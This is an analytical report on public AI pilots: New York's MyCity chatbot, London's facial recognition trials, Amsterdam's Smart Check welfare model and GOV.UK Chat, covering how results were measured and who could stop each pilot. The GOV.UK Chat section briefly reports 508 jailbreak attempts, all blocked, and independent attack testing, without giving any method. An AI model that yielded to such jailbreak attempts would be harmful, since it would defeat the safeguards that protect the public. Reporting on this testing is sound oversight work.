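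Mayor Eric Adams said the city would identify and fix the problems. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an online map service that also made mistakes early on and then improved. But a lawyer with a list of common questions about tips, wages and rent could have found the chatbot's errors in an afternoon, without any public users. The comparison is a fair defence only of errors that cannot be found without real use.

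In March 2025, a year after the reports, the city extended the chatbot from business questions to government services in general. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave inconsistent answers. When auditors asked the same question about business waste twice, it first replied that it had no information and then gave a detailed answer.

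The city and its auditors disagreed about how to count the chatbot's failures. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The technology office said that negative feedback came to about 2.25% of all responses, a figure that counts every unrated answer as satisfactory. The auditors' figure of 71% covers only rated answers and may overstate dissatisfaction, because annoyed users are probably more likely to leave a rating.

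The office also claimed an accuracy rate above 95%. The auditors recalculated it using every question asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August. They recommended structured tests to find the chatbot's flaws. The office replied that it already ran such tests, but gave the auditors only a one-page summary of a test from 2023. Officials also said they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta.

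Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and soon called the chatbot "functionally unusable". The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had read the coverage and suggested shutting down the chatbot to save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down and put up a notice that its "beta test has ended", although nobody had decided in advance when the test would end.

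The chatbot's foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build, though Mamdani put the cost at around $500,000. The whole MyCity programme had cost more than $100 million, so closing the chatbot saved little. Closing it also ended the duty to make its answers reliable.

### Facial recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Cameras scanned the faces of people in public places, and software compared them with a watchlist. When the software reported a match, officers decided whether to stop the person. Fussey and Murray (2019) watched the last six trials from the control rooms and on the street, and described them in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*.

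| What happened to the matches | Number |
|---|---|
| Matches that the researchers could analyse | 42 |
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and an identity check showed the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and an identity check confirmed the match | 8 |

The software was therefore verifiably right in eight of 42 cases, or 19%. *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police* (Davies, 2019) reported a claim that the other 81% of people flagged were innocent. The evidence doesn't establish this, because nobody knows who the four people lost in the crowd were, and officers never checked the identities of the 16 they had ruled out. Among the 22 people whom officers did check, the software was wrong 64% of the time.

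The Met preferred to count errors as a share of all faces scanned, which it put at about one in 1,000. Both figures can be true. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and the software correctly flags the two who are on the watchlist. If it also wrongly flags one passer-by in 1,000, ten of its 12 alerts will be wrong. An officer deciding how much to trust an alert needs the researchers' figure, because the Met's measures how likely a random pedestrian is to be flagged by mistake.

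The researchers' most serious criticism was of the trials' design. The Met had planned how to measure technical performance, but had no clear plan for finding out whether the technology was useful to the police. It also tested the software during real operations, so a match could lead to an arrest. Avoiding the cameras, which in research would mean declining to take part, can look suspicious to a police officer.

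Police in Berlin ran such a trial with a watchlist of volunteers, and American tests measured the software's performance in live conditions without any police response. Either method would have shown how often the software was wrong without stopping 14 people by mistake, but not how officers behave when they receive an alert. That behaviour mattered because Fussey and Murray found that officers tended to presume they should intervene.

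The watchlists also caused problems because they included people "wanted" for very different reasons, from those sought by a court to those the police only wished to question. Some entries were out of date, so officers stopped people over a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with, then arrested them for a lesser one that would probably not have put them on the list.

In Parikiaki's *London Policing Ethics Panel final report on the Met's trial* (2019), the Met said it had used the cameras openly, with posters and leaflets, and had limited the watchlist in the final trials to people wanted for violent offences. Fussey and Murray offered the Met a chance to reply before they published their report, but it declined. According to Thompson's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (2019), the Met attacked the findings after publication, calling the report's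 tone negative and unbalanced and saying the trials had identified wanted offenders. Thompson says the Met commissioned the report, but the researchers say they had outside funding.

Fussey and Murray also concluded that a court might well find the trials unlawful, because no law explicitly authorised them and the Met had not properly considered whether they were necessary. During the trials, the Met had acknowledged that there was "no specific legal framework" for the technology, according to the Greater London Authority's *Independent panel delivers report on police's use*.

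### The South Wales ruling and what followed

Another force, South Wales Police, faced the legal test. It had begun its own trial in 2017 and used live facial recognition about 50 times over the next two years. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued because he believed the cameras had scanned him while he was Christmas shopping and again at a peaceful protest against the arms trade (Fussey and Murray, 2023).

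The High Court sided with the police in September 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully in three ways:

- Its policies left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.
- Its data protection impact assessment was inadequate, because it wrongly assumed that the force had respected people's right to privacy.
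- It had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its duty to promote equality required.

The judges did not ban the technology, and they rejected Bridges's argument that its use had been disproportionate. But under the ruling, a police trial cannot postpone such duties. They applied to all the deployments in the case, even though the force was still trying out the technology.

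The bias check was "met late". The Met and South Wales Police had the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, test the software, and the laboratory published the results in 2023. It found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the settings the forces normally used, but at more sensitive settings the software wrongly matched Black people more often. The forces could have commissioned the same test before 2017, because it didn't require stopping anyone on the street.

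In January 2020, about six months after Fussey and Murray published their report, the Met announced that it would use the technology in regular operations. It did so before the test and the Court of Appeal's ruling. According to its annual report, in the year to September 2025 the Met used live facial recognition about 200 times, scanned more than three million faces and made over 960 arrests as a result. It counted ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people. Ten alerts are too few to measure bias, but the overall error rate is far lower than in the trials.

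That improvement supports the Met's view that the technology would get better, but it doesn't show that the trials were a good way to find out or that the postponed legal work was unnecessary. The Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework only in December 2025, more than nine years after the first London trial.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much of the safety work on its welfare model, Smart Check, before the pilot. The model scored benefit applications and flagged those that investigators should examine. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more real errors among them. An investigation can delay a payment or lead to an unannounced home visit, and more than half of investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

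The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city then defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of all applicants in every group. The first version's results, published in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, show how much depends on that definition.

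| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, but unfair to Dutch applicants by the share of flags that were mistaken, which was higher for them. The two measures can disagree because the groups' applications were labelled as worth investigating at different rates. The published figures imply rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. The labels reflected human judgements, which may have been biased.

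The city tested this version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and the people flagged faced no consequences. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The team then reweighted the training data, counting some past cases more heavily than others. This removed most of the gap between the two groups on the old applications.

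In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. (The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse, and from April to July according to the city's register.) The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, with women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

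The model probably flagged too many applications for investigation because more than half of the cases in its training data were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could probably have corrected this by raising the score at which the model flagged an application. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed.

Some of the gap may have been chance. Suppose half the applicants were women, giving 800 people in each group, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. A gap at least that large in either direction would appear about 8% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, and these numbers give his view some support. But the city needed evidence that the model was fair, and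 the pilot had not produced any.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with such bias. The Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, had asked the city to drop the experiment in March 2022. It argued that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

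Of these cases, this is the best argument for learning from real use, because tests on old applications had suggested that the bias was mostly gone. The city needed new applications to discover otherwise, but it could have run the reweighted model on them without letting its flags affect anyone, and had experts check the flagged cases separately, as it had done with the first version.

The design may also have made it harder for the city to answer one of the pilot's two questions, whether the model was fairer and more accurate than caseworkers. According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. However, the Pulitzer Center reports that a human also reviewed each application.

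The unfairness continued after Amsterdam ended the pilot. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times and still not delivered it.

The public record is out of date too. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and lists the model as out of use. It still includes the claim that the model can judge better than staff which applications to investigate, and omits the pilot's results.

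### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services using guidance from the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS) widened access in steps and published results along the way. GDS said in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that before each phase, the team had considered what it wanted to learn.

| Stage | People | Result or change |
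|---|---|---|
| First private pilot, reported January 2024 | 1,000 invited, after tests with about a dozen | Nearly 70% found the answers useful |
| Website pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136, who asked 23,838 questions | GDS taught the chatbot to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous |
| App pilot, October 2025 | 641, who asked 2,670 questions in four weeks | 90% accuracy; the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope |
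| Quiet launch in the GOV.UK app, 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 by mid-May | Same level of performance, according to GDS |
| Official launch in the app, 14 May 2026 | All users of the app | GDS plans further features |

Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met every requirement for published guidance, and many of the failures were incomplete answers. During this period, GDS also switched the underlying model from the technology behind ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. The gain may therefore owe as much to newer models as to lessons from the pilots.

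UKAuthority's *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK* reported that just under 65% of users were satisfied in the first private pilot. Satisfaction hardly changed in the app pilot, at 64%, but that figure seems to rest on only 45 survey responses, so the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower.

GDS recorded 508 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot during the two public pilots, and its safeguards stopped all of them. By the rule of three, that gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of similar attempts would succeed. Skilled attackers may succeed more often than curious members of the public. A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the AI Security Institute and Anthropic had helped with guardrails and attack testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic supplies the model, so the institute's tests are the more independent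 check.

By the official launch, people had asked more than 15,000 questions in the app. If the chatbot answered 88% of them with 90% accuracy, about 1,300 answers were wrong or incomplete. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) says that the chatbot does not try to give advice and tells users when to check the original guidance. Those limits matter more than the accuracy score. The auditors estimated that New York's chatbot was 85% to 93% accurate, in the same range as Britain's 90%, although they and GDS measured accuracy differently.

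Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) still called the chatbot "experimental" on 15 May, the day after its official launch. GDS had said in March that it would start testing how to bring the chatbot to the much larger GOV.UK website later in 2026.

### What auditors found about other British pilots

Few British pilots have such a full public record. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Of these, 37% had deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning it, but only 30% had risk and quality checks that explicitly covered AI. At least 40% were therefore piloting or planning AI without such checks.

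The parliamentary Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) concluded that the British government had "no systematic mechanism" for collecting and sharing lessons from pilots, and that there was little evidence of successful use at scale. Outsiders could not have collected the lessons themselves, because by January 2025 British public bodies had published only 33 records about the algorithms they used to help make decisions. Auditors in the United States found a similar gap in how federal agencies learned from buying AI.

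Scale was still a problem in June 2026, when the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) acknowledged that expanding AI projects beyond pilots had been "slow and resource intensive" and that teams had trouble showing the projects' value early. The same month, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) criticised the government's plan for digital services for having no overall measures of success. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) gives audit committees points to consider when overseeing the planning, deployment and expansion of AI.

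Most of these reviewers worry that too few pilots grow, which is a reasonable concern about public money, but growth is a poor measure of a good pilot. By that measure, Smart Check would be a failure and London's facial recognition a success. None of these reviews reports how many pilots ended because of a measured result, how many grew despite one, and how many faded away, which would be more useful to know.

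### Who could say no

| Pilot | Stated question | Measured result | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity chatbot | No test for leaving beta | Accuracy above 95% according to the city, 85% to 93% according to auditors | The mayor |
| London facial recognition | Does the software work in live conditions? No clear plan for judging its value to policing | 8 of 42 matches confirmed | The Met, or a court if someone sued |
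| Smart Check | Is the model fairer and more accurate than caseworkers? | New bias, more investigations and little gain in accuracy | The official for social affairs |
| GOV.UK Chat | Aims set before each phase, but no pass mark in the published results | 90% accuracy | GDS and the ministers above it |

Amsterdam's pilot was the only one that ended because of a bad result. The city had two tests that the model could fail, and the person who decided whether to continue was not on the team that had built it. The team wanted to continue, and probably would have if the decision had been theirs. Stopping was also easy because caseworkers could resume the screening.

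The Met ran its trials, chose what to measure and decided what to do next. Fussey and Murray could publish their findings but could not make the force act on them. Bridges, who said cameras had scanned him in 2017 and 2018, had to go to court, where he lost in 2019 and won on appeal in 2020. A lawsuit is a slow way to stop a pilot, and it depends on somebody noticing the cameras and being willing to sue.

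New York's mayor had the power to close the chatbot from the first day. Adams chose to keep it running in March 2024, and Mamdani later decided to close it based on much the same evidence that Adams had received. The differences were the mayor and the state of the budget. If the city had said in 2023 that it would close the chatbot if it gave unlawful advice, and keep it closed until the errors were fixed, Adams could have left it open only by breaking a public promise.

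GOV.UK Chat has not faced this test because its results were good enough for GDS to continue. But GDS has not published a minimum score, and an accuracy of 85% might also have led to a launch. It could set a minimum before the chatbot reaches the website, where far more people would see its mistakes.
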